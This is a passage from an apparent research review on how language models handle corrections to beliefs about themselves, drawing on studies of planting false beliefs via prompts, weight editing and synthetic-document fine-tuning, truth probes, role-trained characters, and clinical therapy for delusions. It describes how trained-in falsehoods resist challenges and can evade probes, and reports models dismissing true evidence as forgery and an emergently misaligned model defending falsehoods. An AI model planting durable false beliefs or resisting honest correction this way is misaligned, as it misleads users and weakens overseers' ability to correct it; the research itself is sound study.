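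Some of these questions are harder to mark than they look. In one example, the premise is that excessive rain makes deserts expand, and the question is whether excessive rain promotes the growth of cactuses. The intended answer is yes, because deserts are good for cactuses. But a model could accept the premise and still answer no because too much rain kills cactuses. So the failures partly reflect disagreement about how much real-world knowledge the premise is supposed to override.

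A corrected self-belief raises the same difficulty. A model that learns it is running in 2026 has to give up its assumption about the year but keep its knowledge of when people were born. Models can make some inferences of this kind. In the identity-swap experiment, they changed their stated knowledge cutoff to match an assigned name. This may have been easier because their training text links well-known model names directly to cutoff dates, so they only had to recall a fact about the new name.

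### Taking away a reason

A correction can also remove a reason without supplying a new answer. Telling Gemini 2.5 that it has no internal clock would be an example. Park and colleagues tested how ten models with downloadable weights respond when a user withdraws a reason. Their simplest task works like this:

1. The prompt states a rule: choose the candidate who has priority, or if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score.
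2. Candidate A has 7 points, B has 9 and C has 5. B has priority. The model correctly chooses B.
3. The user withdraws the statement that B has priority and asks again.

B is still the right answer because it has the highest score. In other cases, a different candidate had the highest score, so the model should have changed its answer. All ten models chose correctly at first. After the withdrawal, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should have changed, but only 46.7% of the time when it should have stayed the same.

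Many of the models treated the loss of one reason for an answer as a reason to reject the answer. When Park and colleagues let the models write out brief reasoning, accuracy in the cases where the answer should have stayed the same rose to 74.5%. In some of the remaining errors, the model dropped a candidate altogether once it had lost priority and compared only the other two. Belief revision logic separates giving up a belief from adopting its opposite, but these models treated them as the same.

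Instructions to reconsider did not help much. Asking five of the models to review the remaining evidence raised their accuracy on the unchanged answers by 8.6 points in the priority task and by 3.2 points on average across four tasks. A general request to be accurate raised it by 7.0 and 1.4 points, so most of the benefit in the priority task did not depend on telling the models what to reconsider. Fine-tuning on the priority task brought all five models close to 100% on that task, but raised accuracy on the unchanged answers in the other tasks by only 2 to 6 points on average.

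Individual models differed widely from these averages. Without special instructions or training, Qwen3-14B kept the right answer in only 17% of the priority cases where it should have, while Llama-3.1-8B did so in 91%. The pattern also reversed in one of the other tasks, which involved keeping track of changing situations, where models did somewhat worse when the answer should have changed. We therefore can't conclude that models in general give way too easily.

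All the evidence in these puzzles was in the prompt, whereas a model's belief about itself may also have support from training, which no user can remove. Still, the results suggest that a user could talk a model out of a true belief about itself. Suppose a model correctly names its maker and cites its system prompt as the reason. A user who persuades it that the system prompt is unreliable might also make it drop the right answer, even if its training supports that answer too.

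### Why a correction may seem to do nothing and then work

A correction may affect a model even when its answer stays the same. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) measured how the probability of an answer changes as evidence builds up in the prompt. They asked small open models questions such as "Is the following statement something you would say?" Before each question, they placed up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant had answered like a particular character, such as a psychopath or a narcissist. These questions test something closer to a self-belief than questions about films do, but they concern character traits rather than the model's name or maker.

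The probability that the model answered in character rose slowly at first, then very quickly, and then leveled off. Bigelow and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule, applied to the logarithm of the odds. In simplified form, after N examples:

log odds of the character = starting log odds + k × N^(1−α)

Here k measures how strongly the examples favor the character, and α, a number between 0 and 1, makes each additional example count for less. With invented values of −6 for the starting log odds, 1 for k and 0.5 for α, the probabilities would be as follows.

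| Examples | Log odds | Probability of the character |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% |
| 9 | −3 | 5% |
| 25 | −1 | 27% |
| 36 | 0 | 50% |
| 64 | 2 | 88% |
| 100 | 4 | 98% |

The first nine examples shift the log odds by three, more than the last 36 do, but the model would still almost always answer as before. A user who stopped there would think the examples had no effect.

The researchers could also shift the whole curve by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the model's internal activations. They interpret this as changing the starting log odds. Their formula predicted probabilities in held-out data with a correlation of 0.98, averaged over five sets of questions. However, the examples showed the assistant behaving in a new way, whereas correcting a model means telling it that it is wrong. Nobody has shown that the effects of repeated corrections add up the way the effects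 of examples do.

The formula also suggests when a system prompt might lose its effect over a long conversation. The prompt names the model only once, at the start. If the model uses another name in many later replies, their combined weight could eventually exceed the prompt's, and the change might then look sudden. A long conversation about cooking would add no evidence about the name, so according to the formula, length alone should not matter. Real models may also be less influenced by early text for other reasons. When Microsoft described Bing's trouble in long sessions, it did not separate the effect of their length from the effect of their content.

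Most of the correction experiments are too short to measure such fading. Jeripity Venkata used two turns, as did Park and colleagues. Smith and colleagues questioned Gemini at greater length, and the assigned name held up well, but they don't report how this changed from turn to turn. A deployer whose users talk to a model for hours can't assume from these results that a name in the system prompt will last.

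### How the same model can be stubborn and too yielding

Language models tend to agree with their users, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Sun and colleagues note that a model asked to confirm a statement often agrees with whichever side the user takes, and that larger and more heavily instructed models do this more. This makes it surprising that some models argue for several turns about what year it is.

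The experiments suggest that the same model can reject a correction in some circumstances and accept one in others. In the argument with Gemini 2.5, three conditions favored the old answer: the model had already stated its view, the correction came from a user, and the date looked impossible to a model whose training text ended earlier. When a system prompt assigns a name before the conversation starts, the model is more likely to accept it, even if it is false, because the model has made no claim yet, its developers trained it to obey system prompts, and the name is plausible.

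Kimi K3 called itself Claude in some conversations without a system prompt, but often refused the name when a system prompt assigned it. Neither the position of the text nor the plausibility of the name explains this difference. Training the model specifically not to claim to be Claude might explain it, if that training taught the model to reject the instruction but did not remove its habit of using the name.

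The evidence for the account also comes from experiments that differ in many ways. The work on documents and withdrawn reasons did not involve models' beliefs about themselves, and the work on assigned names mostly gave models false names, whereas a deployer wants to replace a false name with a true one. A direct test would start with a model that reliably gives the same wrong answer, such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which usually names OpenAI as its maker. Researchers could give it the same true sentence about its maker in the system prompt or in a user's message, before or after it had named OpenAI, and then check its answers several turns later.

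## Experiments that train in a false belief and then challenge it

When researchers find a model with a false belief about itself, they rarely know where the belief came from. GLM 5.2 may have read the name Claude in hidden text, and the endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick called itself Gemma 4 and was apparently right. If such a model keeps its answer under questioning, nobody can tell how much training produced that answer. Researchers who plant a false belief themselves know that the claim is false, how the model acquired it and what the same model answered beforehand. They can also plant one claim in several ways and compare how well each version withstands challenges.

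In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models on false claims about the world, such as the right temperature for baking a cake, and then challenged them. They tested all three parts of belief depth: indirect use, challenge and internal representation. The results apply to self-beliefs only by analogy. But the researchers compared a claim that a model had only read in its prompt with the same claim trained into its weights, which the experiments in the previous section could not do.

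### Twenty-four false claims and three ways to plant them

The claims came in four grades of plausibility.

| Grade | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | 5 | President Trump dropped his April 2025 tariff plan within days |
| Events before it ends | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehoods | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
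| Egregious falsehoods | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of the distance |

For the newest events, the model often leaned toward the false version even before it was trained on it. The researchers had picked surprising real events, so a story in which those events never happened looked more likely to the model. Gemini 3 had a similar problem with news from 2025.

Slocum and colleagues wrote a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which each claim was true. They then planted the claims one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, using three methods:

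1. System prompt. Claude wrote 20 prompts that were as convincing as possible, and the researchers used whichever worked best.
2. Direct editing. A program called AlphaEdit changed selected weights so that, for example, the model would link cake baking to 450°F instead of 350°F.
3. Synthetic documents. A language model wrote about 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated the claim as true. The researchers trained Llama on these, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. Writing the documents cost about $80 per claim.

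Direct editing did badly on nearly everything. It often changed one consequence of a claim and left the others unchanged, much as Hase and colleagues found with their small edited model. The comparison between prompts and documents is more useful.

### Indirect use

The researchers tested indirect use with tasks that depended on a claim but didn't mention it. For the cake claim, they asked Llama to write code for a smart oven, advise on safety in a commercial kitchen, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the truth.

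Llama used the planted claims in these tasks whether they came from a prompt or from training documents, but it used egregious claims less. Some effects extended to surprisingly distant topics. For example, training on documents about cubic gravity changed the model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

The variety of the documents mattered most for indirect tasks. When the researchers trained Llama on 40,000 paraphrases of a single description, it answered direct questions about as well as before but used the claim much less in indirect tasks. If names work the same way, a model trained on thousands of variations of "Who are you?" could answer that question perfectly and still get STEMMA's museum label prompt wrong.

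### Warnings, critiques and debates

The prompted and document-trained models responded differently when challenged. In one challenge, the researchers used a system prompt that began, "You were just finetuned on something false," and included an instruction to answer from common sense and first principles. In another, they asked the model to find the errors in a text that contained the planted claim. In a third, Claude Sonnet 4 argued against the claim for four turns.

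In the Kansas example, 59% of voters had actually rejected the amendment. After the warning, the prompted model answered that voters had defeated it, but the document-trained model answered that it had passed by 52% to 48%, "according to verified information". When asked to find the error in a text making the same claim, the document-trained model raised a minor objection about the abortion ban that supposedly followed and again concluded that the amendment had passed.

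Slocum and colleagues report most of these results in charts, and the general pattern is as follows.

| Test | Planted by system prompt | Planted by documents |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect use | Used | Used |
| Warning about false training | Large drop | Slight drop |
| Critique of a text | Usually rejected | Usually kept |
| Four-turn debate | Often abandoned | Usually kept |

The egregious claims were the main exception in the right-hand column. The model trained on cubic gravity used the false law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. It had kept enough ordinary physics to catch the error once it was asked to look for one.

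How well a claim took hold depended largely on the probability that the model gave to the false answer before it was trained on the claim. This probability accounted for nearly 60% of the variation between claims on most tests. The model's own ratings of the claims' plausibility predicted the results much less well. As with the source rankings that Schuster and colleagues measured, the model's stated opinion was a poor guide to its behavior.

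Extra reasoning did not help either. The researchers planted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that can reason at length before answering, and encouraged it to question its knowledge and look for contradictions. It changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one answer, it noted that 350°F is the common advice for cakes but still settled on 450°F. The researchers suspect that current training does little to encourage models to criticize beliefs they already hold.

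The debates may make the planted beliefs look firmer than they were. In the published debate about Kansas with the document-trained model, Claude mainly argued that a four-point margin was too narrow to change the law so quickly. This is a poor argument, since an amendment can pass by a narrow margin. Claude also never gave the real result. A well-informed person who believed the amendment had passed might not have changed their mind either.

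The comparison between prompts and documents is also slightly uneven. A prompted model still has the correct answer in its weights, so a challenge can make it revert to that answer. After training on 40,000 documents, the correct answer is much weaker. The tests therefore measure the strength of the old answer as well as the new one. When a deployer corrects a model's name in the system prompt, the old answer is the wrong name, so a challenge can make the model revert to the error.

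### Contradictions and search results

A set of tests in an appendix is closer to a deployer's situation, because the false belief is in the model's weights and the correction comes in the conversation. The researchers first pointed out facts about the world that contradicted the planted claim. The document-trained models did not give up the claim. They often replied that the matter required "a nuanced understanding", which let them accept both the claim and the facts.

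The researchers then faked a web search by the model and supplied the full true account as the result. This substantially reduced the model's agreement with the planted claim. The search result made clear which belief to give up, whereas a bare contradiction had led Bing to give up the correct year.

Slocum and colleagues also varied where the account appeared. It had the least effect in a system prompt, more when it came from a user, and the most in search results. A user's account had more effect when the user presented it with more confidence and authority. The stories about Gemini 3 and GLM 5.2 don't include this comparison, but the results suggest that the source of the text mattered in those conversations too.

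When the search tool returned the false account to a Llama that had never been trained on it, the model accepted it about as readily as the document-trained models had accepted the truth. The result shows how much weight Llama gives to search results, true or false, but it is little evidence of whether Llama can recognize its own mistakes.

The system prompt's last-place result is more surprising. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, it usually kept calling itself Qwen after a user objected. Developers train models to take a name and a role from the system prompt, so models may treat it as an authority on who they are but not on what happened in Kansas. That would be good for deployers, but the two experiments used different models, and nobody has directly compared how well names and facts hold up when challenged.

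### What a truth probe measures

A model might say that cakes bake at 450°F while something inside it still marks the statement as false. To look for this, researchers use a truth probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They feed the model statements that they know to be true or false and record the activations at the last word of each. They then fit a weight to each number so that a weighted sum separates the two groups:

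probability of true = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b))

Here a is the list of activations, w is the list of fitted weights, and b is a constant. If the probe also sorts statements on subjects outside its training data, it probably detects something more general than the topics it was trained on.

Slocum and colleagues fitted their standard probe on 200 statements about what kind of thing something is, such as whether a named company is an airline, and then applied it to the planted claims. Whether the claims were planted with prompts or documents, the probe generally labeled them true and the original facts false, except for the most egregious claims.

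This counts against the idea that a prompt changes only what a model says. So the researchers built a harder test, called adversarial probing. They planted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller Llama model and added 20 topics that they had not planted. They fitted a probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the last, repeating this for each topic. They included planted true claims so that the probe could not simply detect that a claim had been planted.

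The adversarial probe detected the falsehoods planted by prompting and most of those planted by training on documents, but it missed all the false events dated after the end of the training data and three of the five dated before it. By this measure, a plausible falsehood that a model learns from enough documents can look the same as real knowledge.

Such a probe may flag a claim for reasons other than the model's disbelief. When Slocum and colleagues broke one probe into simpler parts, one part responded to hypothetical scenarios and others to words suggesting that something is normal. The synthetic documents used words like "surprising" far more often than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have been responding partly to the documents' style.

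### Models trained to be historical figures

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, studied something more closely related to identity. They gave Llama 3.3 70B the identities of 15 characters from the past. Ten were real people, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each, they collected 120 false statements that the character would have believed. One of Darwin's was that light travels through an invisible substance called the ether. They compared these statements with false ones on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

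A system prompt alone made Llama answer in character 100% of the time when asked for its name, birthplace, era and occupation. But its truth probe readings changed little. Although the false beliefs of the period scored higher than other falsehoods for all 15 characters, the probe still classified both as clearly false.

The researchers also trained the characters into the model, using two methods. Ordinary fine-tuning used 300 questions with in-character answers for each character. Character training started from a short description of the character's voice and worldview, trained the model to prefer answers that fitted the description, and then trained it on the character's reflections about itself. With both methods, the system prompt describing the character stayed in place during the tests.

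To test the beliefs, the researchers wrote a false claim into the model's previous reply and then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The probe scale in the table runs from 0, the average for false statements, to 1, the average for true ones.

| Llama 3.3 70B | Defended the claim | Reasoned from it | Shift in probe score |
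|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 14.2% | 34.5% | +0.05 |
| Character training | 62.3% | 70.1% | +0.12 |

A model can therefore identify itself as Darwin nearly every time and still give up Darwin's beliefs as soon as they are questioned. The fine-tuned model defended 64.9% of the true statements that its character would have accepted, so it wasn't simply agreeable. Stubbornness alone doesn't explain the character-trained model's results either, since it defended only 13.5% of the falsehoods that its character would have rejected. A smaller model, Qwen 3 8B, showed the same pattern with a narrower gap. It defended 17.3% of the period's false beliefs after fine-tuning and 41.6% after character training.

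The shift in probe scores after character training is less certain than the change in behavior, because its size depended on which probe the researchers used. In a later layer of the network, a probe fitted to the trained model gave a gap of 0.20 between the period's beliefs and the other falsehoods, while one fitted to the original model gave a gap of 0.04. Sturgeon and colleagues attribute most of this difference to the probe's calibration, because the gap was large again once they reset the two ends of the scale for the trained model.

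They also caution that a probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is, which is a concern here because the period's false beliefs are plausible by design. The probes did partly predict behavior. In the fine-tuned models, claims that scored one standard deviation below average survived the challenge about 7% of the time, against 27% for those one standard deviation above. This relationship is too weak for a probe reading to replace challenging the model.

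Training on something unrelated can also make a model harder to correct. Sturgeon and colleagues tested a Llama model that had become broadly malicious after training on bad medical advice, an effect known as emergent misalignment. It defended 56% of the false statements they attributed to it, including ordinary factual errors unrelated to morality, while the original model defended almost none. So when a model resists correction about its name or the year, the cause may be training unrelated to either.

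### Whether the model is only playing along

*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that current tests can't distinguish a model that believes a claim from one that is role-playing the belief, because a model sufficiently committed to the role would also use the claim indirectly and defend it in debate. The post suggests that planting harmful beliefs would work slightly better, since a model might refuse to role-play a belief it considers dangerous, but adds that this doesn't entirely solve the problem.

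Slocum and colleagues told an ordinary Llama to pretend that certain false claims were true, then put it in situations where a false answer would hurt someone. It dropped many of the claims. Models trained on documents that stated the claims kept them, at least for subtle falsehoods and claims about events before the end of the training data. This is decent evidence that training on documents does more than teach a model to pretend.

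When the researchers labeled every training document as false, Llama still absorbed the more plausible claims. It did not absorb even those when they trained it on conversations that told it to pretend the claim was true, and then removed the instruction. Similarly, if a developer trains a new model on another model's conversations, such as Claude's, a note saying that the data came from Claude might not stop the new model from learning "I am Claude".

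### From facts to names

These experiments suggest that a correction in the prompt may change what a model says about itself without removing its internal representation of the old belief. The change in what the model says is well supported. A claim in a prompt affects a wide range of answers, but the model easily abandons it, at least when the claim conflicts with what the model learned in training.

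The part about internal representation is much less certain, because prompts had different effects in the two studies. In the study of planted facts, the standard probe classified a claim made in the prompt as true. In the study of characters, the prompt barely changed the probe's output. One possible reason is that the first set of prompts argued for the exact claim that the researchers then probed, whereas the second assigned a character without stating its beliefs about the ether. If so, telling a model "You are GLM" might change how it represents its name but not its knowledge cutoff or its abilities, unless the prompt mentions those too. Neither study probed a model after correcting a falsehood that was already in its weights, as happens when a user tells a model it is wrong about itself.

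A model trained often enough on "I am ChatGPT" should hold it about as firmly as the plausible claims about Kansas, because the name conflicts with very little else that the model has learned, whereas cubic gravity was brittle because it contradicts so much. But many false names seem less deeply rooted than the planted facts. Llama learned its false facts from English documents and repeated them just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, while Claude Opus 4.8 called itself DeepSeek mainly in simplified Chinese. A name that changes with the language may need much less evidence to correct than one that a model gives everywhere, as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash nearly does.

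The historical characters are the closest either study comes to training a false identity into a model. Their training data included the question "Who are you?" with answers such as "I am Charles Darwin". But the researchers challenged only what the characters believed about the world and never told a model that it was really Llama. When the fine-tuned models gave up a claim, they often stayed in character, so a model trained as Darwin would concede the point about the ether and still speak as Darwin.

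## What therapy for fixed false beliefs has found

Clinicians have spent decades disputing patients' false beliefs, including some about their own identity, and measuring the results. These beliefs come from illness or brain damage, not training text, so the results can only suggest what to try on a model. But therapists have compared several ways of correcting people's beliefs about themselves, which hardly anyone has done with models.

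The magazine Psychiatric Times defines a delusion as a fixed false belief with three attributes: the patient is certain of it, no argument or proof changes it, and its content is implausible or untrue. Other members of the patient's culture generally don't share it. Therapists usually ask patients to rate their conviction, or how certain they are, from 0 to 100%.

Calling delusions "fixed" is an exaggeration. Garety (1985) asked two patients about their delusions every week for ten weeks. One patient rated two beliefs as definitely true at the start and definitely false by the end, apparently helped by a higher dose of medication in week six. The same patient kept a third belief, which they had held less firmly than the other two in the early weeks. Psychiatric Times reports that most patients may already have at least one reason to doubt a delusion before a therapist encourages them to.

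Conviction and behavior can change separately. Hole, Rush and Beck (1979) interviewed eight patients repeatedly, including a man who spent 16 hours a day preparing lawsuits against the government, which he believed had caused his breakdown. Two weeks after the study, he dropped several of the lawsuits as a waste of time, though he was still 100% certain that the government was to blame.

Brett-Jones, Garety and Hemsley (1987) asked nine patients how they would react to an imagined event that contradicted their delusion. In about three quarters of the interviews, the patients mostly refused to treat the event as evidence against the delusion. Those who eventually rejected their delusions had responded more rationally. In the forum post about official names, Kimi K2 Thinking was asked a similar hypothetical question, but nobody has checked whether a model's answer to such a question predicts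 how it responds to a real correction.

### Gentle and direct ways to dispute a delusion

Watts, Powell and Austin (1973) worried that arguing with patients would strengthen their delusions, since people may defend a position harder when pushed to give it up. Psychologists call this reactance. To avoid it, Watts and colleagues set four rules for the therapist.

1. Start with the beliefs that the patient holds least strongly.
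2. Ask the patient to consider another explanation, not to adopt it.
3. Dispute the evidence for the belief, not the belief itself.
4. Encourage the patient to state the arguments against it.

After a promising trial on one man, the researchers treated two more, both of whom avoided company because they thought they looked feminine. Each man had six sessions of muscle relaxation, six of belief modification under the four rules, and six of gradual exposure to the situations he avoided. The table shows how strongly the men held their beliefs on average, on a scale from 0 to 4.

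| Patient | At the start | Relaxation done | Belief modification done | Exposure done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First man | 2.4 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Second man | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Both men's ratings fell by 0.7 of a point after belief modification and did not fall after any other treatment. But neither man was close to certain of his belief at the start. And because the researchers took ratings only at the end of each stage, a delayed effect of the relaxation sessions could have produced the same drop.

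Milton, Patwa and Hafner (1978) compared the gentle method with confrontation. They randomly assigned 16 patients who had been deluded for at least five years to one of the two methods. In the confrontation group, the therapist began with the strongest beliefs, denied them politely but firmly, and argued that the patients must be mistaken or they would not be in hospital. In the other group, the therapist followed the rules of Watts and colleagues and avoided disagreeing wherever possible. Each patient had five weekly sessions and rated ten of their own beliefs from 0 to 8. Seven patients in each group completed all the measures.

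After five sessions, conviction had fallen slightly in both groups, but neither fall was statistically significant. Six weeks later, the fall in the gentle group was significant, and significantly larger than in the confrontation group. Four of the seven confronted patients were more convinced at the end of treatment than at the start, while nobody in the gentle group was more convinced at the end of the study.

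It is hard to attribute this result to tone alone, because the therapists also varied the order, starting with the strongest beliefs in one group and the weakest in the other. The study also had only 14 patients. Confrontation did have some benefit, since social anxiety fell significantly only in that group.

Direct argument has also worked in at least one case. Shapiro and Ravenette (1959) spent eight sessions showing a man that his beliefs about a persecuting association were plainly false and that holding them was a sign of illness. He rated eight paranoid statements as definitely the case at the start and none at the end. *Delusions: when to confront the facts of life* argues that confrontation may have an important role, and that its value depends on the patient's conviction and diagnosis, how far the delusion has developed, and how understandable it is given the patient's life.

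Even a mild challenge phrased as a question can provoke resistance. *Addressing Delusions in Women and Men with Delusional Disorder* describes recordings of five psychiatrists talking with 14 hospital patients. When the psychiatrists questioned a patient's logic or suggested another explanation, the patient often became defensive. These challenges included questions such as "Could it have been a coincidence?"

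Patients may accept a different explanation more easily if it accounts for what they experienced. Johnson, Ross and Mastria (1977) treated a man who believed that an invisible "warm form" had twice had sex with him. They assured him that the sensations were real and arranged to measure the next occurrence. Their instrument registered nothing, but they saw him moving his legs in a way that could have caused the sensations. He accepted this explanation and kept to it for the next six months, even when relatives suggested that demons or other supernatural beings were responsible. He was only one patient, with a tentative diagnosis, but the correction held when other people disputed it, which few of these studies checked.

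### Three men who each claimed to be Christ

In July 1959, the social psychologist Milton Rokeach brought together three patients at Ypsilanti State Hospital in Michigan who each believed he was Jesus Christ. Rokeach hoped that meeting two rivals would force each man to reconsider. According to Shepherd (2012), in *The Three Christs of Ypsilanti*, Clyde was 70 and had been in hospital for 17 years, Joseph was 58 and had been there for almost 20, and Leon was 38 and had been there for 5. They shared a ward and met daily for two years.

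All three men agreed that there could be only one Christ, and each concluded that he was the one. The writer Jenny Diski describes how each explained away the other two. Joseph decided that Clyde and Leon were insane because they were in a mental hospital. This was a reasonable inference, but he did not apply it to himself. Leon called the other two "hollowed-out instrumental gods". Clyde thought the other two were dead and, according to Slate, attributed their claims to machines inside them. The contradiction showed the men that at least two of them were wrong, but it gave none of them a reason to think he was one of the two.

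Leon later asked to be called Dr Righteous Idealed Dung. Rokeach believed that Leon still secretly thought he was Christ and had taken a humble name to stop the arguments. The new name was therefore poor evidence that Leon's belief had changed.

Rokeach then sent Leon and Joseph forged letters. Leon's were supposedly from Madame Yeti Woman, a wife he had imagined, and Joseph's from the head of the hospital, whom he called Dad. The letters changed some of what the men did. Leon, who cared nothing for money, spent some as his "wife" instructed, and Joseph went to church for a while. But when Rokeach, writing as Dad, asked Joseph to sign a statement that he was not Jesus Christ, Joseph refused to "tell a lie".

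The letters were cruel as well as dishonest. Leon struggled to hold back tears over one that contained a dollar. Another time, he went to meet his wife at an appointed time, found nobody there and came back furious. Rokeach had first tried a version of the experiment on his two young daughters, calling each by the other's name at dinner, and had stopped when they began to cry. He thought patients had little to lose. Leon told him early on that he was using one patient against another, and Rokeach eventually agreed. He wrote in a 1981 afterword, which Wilson quotes in *Stranger in a Strange Land*, that he had "no right, even in the name of science, to play God".

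The study is also weak as an experiment. Rokeach planned to compare the men with three women who had other delusions, but he lost interest in the women, so nobody knows how the men would have fared if left alone. The study is valuable for its record of how people who are wrong about who they are explain away contradictions.

### Cognitive behavioral therapy

Cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT) for psychosis, the group of conditions in which people have delusions or hallucinations, took the opposite approach to Rokeach's. *Delusions* (2004), a short guide for psychiatrists, recommends that the psychiatrist first ask how certain the patient is, from 0 to 100%, and then suggest that they examine the belief together, as a scientist or detective would. The patient then usually sets out the evidence, looks for other explanations and tests the belief.

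Alford (1980) used much of this procedure with a 22-year-old man who believed that a witch followed him everywhere. Between sessions, the man wrote down other interpretations of his evidence in a log book. His conviction had varied between 45 and 80% before treatment, and it fell to zero over 15 days of treatment. It stayed low when Alford suspended treatment and then resumed it. Correcting the belief about the witch did not settle a related one. Three months later, the man still thought he had imagined the witch, but he had begun to wonder again whether the voices he heard came from another dimension.

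*The measurement and modification of delusional behaviour* (1989), a doctoral thesis, separated a structured verbal challenge from a reality test, in which the patient checks the belief against the facts. In *Measurement and modification of delusional beliefs* (1990), two of six patients gave up their beliefs completely and three became significantly less convinced. Treatment started at a different time for each patient, so an outside event is unlikely to have caused the improvements.

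Patients rarely run such tests on their own. *Cognitive therapy for delusions in schizophrenia* (2021) lists avoidance among the things that may keep a delusion going, since a person who stays away from a supposed danger never finds out that it isn't there. Even when a test is run, it can fail to persuade. Hole asked a patient who claimed to be telepathic to name a written word that Hole was concentrating on. The patient couldn't, but he blamed interference from the devil, and his belief in his powers was unaffected. Gemini 3 similarly explained away contrary evidence when it called Karpathy's news stories forgeries.

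Larger studies find a small average benefit. Most concern persecutory delusions, in which people wrongly believe that others intend to harm them. *A life more ordinary* cites meta-analyses in which earlier forms of CBT reduced these delusions by 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, the average treated patient does better than about 62 to 66% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the therapy had no benefit.

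The Feeling Safe Programme aims to improve on earlier therapy. Patients choose from up to five modules on sleep, worry, self-confidence, voices and finding safety. Judging by these titles, much of the therapy addresses what maintains the fear rather than whether the belief is true. In *Targeting Recovery in Persistent Persecutory Delusions*, an early study of 11 patients, seven had recovered from their delusion by the end. Conviction fell by an average of 36.7 points, but with so few patients the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 69, and there was no comparison group.

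*Comparison of a theoretically driven cognitive therapy (the Feeling Safe Programme)* reports the randomized trial that followed. The patients had held their delusions for at least three months, with at least 60% conviction. Half received Feeling Safe, and the others received befriending from the same therapists, so any difference between the groups should come from the content of the therapy rather than from sympathetic company. Assessors who did not know which treatment each patient had received measured the results at six and twelve months. By the end of treatment, conviction had fallen further with Feeling Safe than with befriending. *Learning How to Improve the Treatment of Persecutory Delusions*, a later analysis, gives the group sizes as 64 and 66. Patients attended an average of 19.1 sessions of Feeling Safe or 16.4 of befriending, so the groups also differed slightly in the amount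 of treatment they received.

Average results hide how differently patients respond to therapy. *Theory driven psychological therapy for persecutory delusions* tracked patients' conviction in their delusions from session to session and grouped the patients by how it changed. Three of the groups were as follows.

| Group | Conviction at the start | Later conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Little improvement | 95% | Still above 90% after 19 sessions |
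| Large improvement | 88% | 80% after nine sessions, then down to about 15% |
| Moderate improvement | 70% | Below 50% by session 16 |

After nine sessions, a therapist might easily have given up on the second group. The 2004 guide advises that patients who remain 100% certain over several visits probably won't respond, yet some patients in this group had been 100% certain before therapy began. (The guide could still be right about those who never move at all.)

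The slow start and sudden fall resemble the curve that Bigelow and colleagues measured when they added examples to a model's prompt. But if the patients worked through modules of six to eight weeks each, as in Feeling Safe, their conviction may simply have started to fall when they reached one that helped. The group that hardly improved also had the least positive beliefs about other people, which might have made them less willing to trust a therapist. That would fit the idea that a correction fails when someone rejects the source instead of the belief.

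SlowMo, a shorter therapy supported by digital tools, targets reasoning directly by encouraging people to slow down. *Effects of SlowMo, a Blended Digital Therapy Targeting Reasoning, on Paranoia* reports a randomized trial of 361 people that compared SlowMo plus usual care with usual care alone. Self-reported paranoia, the main outcome, was not significantly lower with SlowMo at 24 weeks. It had improved at 12 weeks, and feelings of persecution and observer-rated paranoia were better at both times. Because the comparison group received no extra attention, these benefits might come partly from contact with a therapist.

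### The bias against disconfirmatory evidence

Some of the difficulty may lie in how people handle unwelcome evidence in general. The standard test uses stories that have nothing to do with anyone's delusions. *The hyper-systemizing hypothesis* gives an example:

1. The participant reads that Jenny can't fall asleep, and rates how plausible four explanations are. Two are lures, which seem likely at first: Jenny is nervous about an exam, or worried about her ill mother. One is absurd. The true one is that Jenny is excited about Christmas morning.
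2. Two more statements appear, one at a time, and the participant rates the explanations again after each. One says that Jenny can't wait until it is finally morning.
3. The lures should now get lower ratings and the true explanation a higher one.

People who keep rating the lures as plausible show a bias against disconfirmatory evidence. *Relating latent factors of reasoning, affect, and cognition to the delusional experience* scores this bias by adding a participant's average rating of the absurd explanations to the average rating of the lures after the last statement. A high total means the new facts made too little difference.

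*Reasoning and interpretation cognitive biases related to psychotic characteristics*, a review of earlier reviews, found a medium-to-large association between inflexible beliefs and conviction among patients with delusions. The association doesn't show which causes which, since holding a delusion for years could make a person less flexible.

The name of the bias may also be misleading. *Fast and slow thinking in distressing delusions* describes a study that included 43 patients with delusions. Those with severe delusions rated the disproved explanations too high and the true ones too low. They seem to have made less use of all the evidence, whether it supported an explanation or contradicted it. The name suits language models better, given how they handled opposing evidence in the comparison with Bayesian norms.

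Patients do accept some corrections. *Belief Revision and Delusions* notes that in work by Woodward and colleagues, people with schizophrenia readily revised false beliefs they held weakly and resisted correction only on strongly held ones, as entrenchment would predict. In the paper's own experiment, participants gave an answer, said how confident they were, and could then change it after hearing advice. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely, 15 patients who were often confident in their first answers averaged 0.24, and 17 healthy participants averaged 0.09. Both groups mostly ignored the advice, but the patients did so no more than the healthy participants. The groups were too small to conclude that patients take advice better than healthy people, but the patients could clearly take some.

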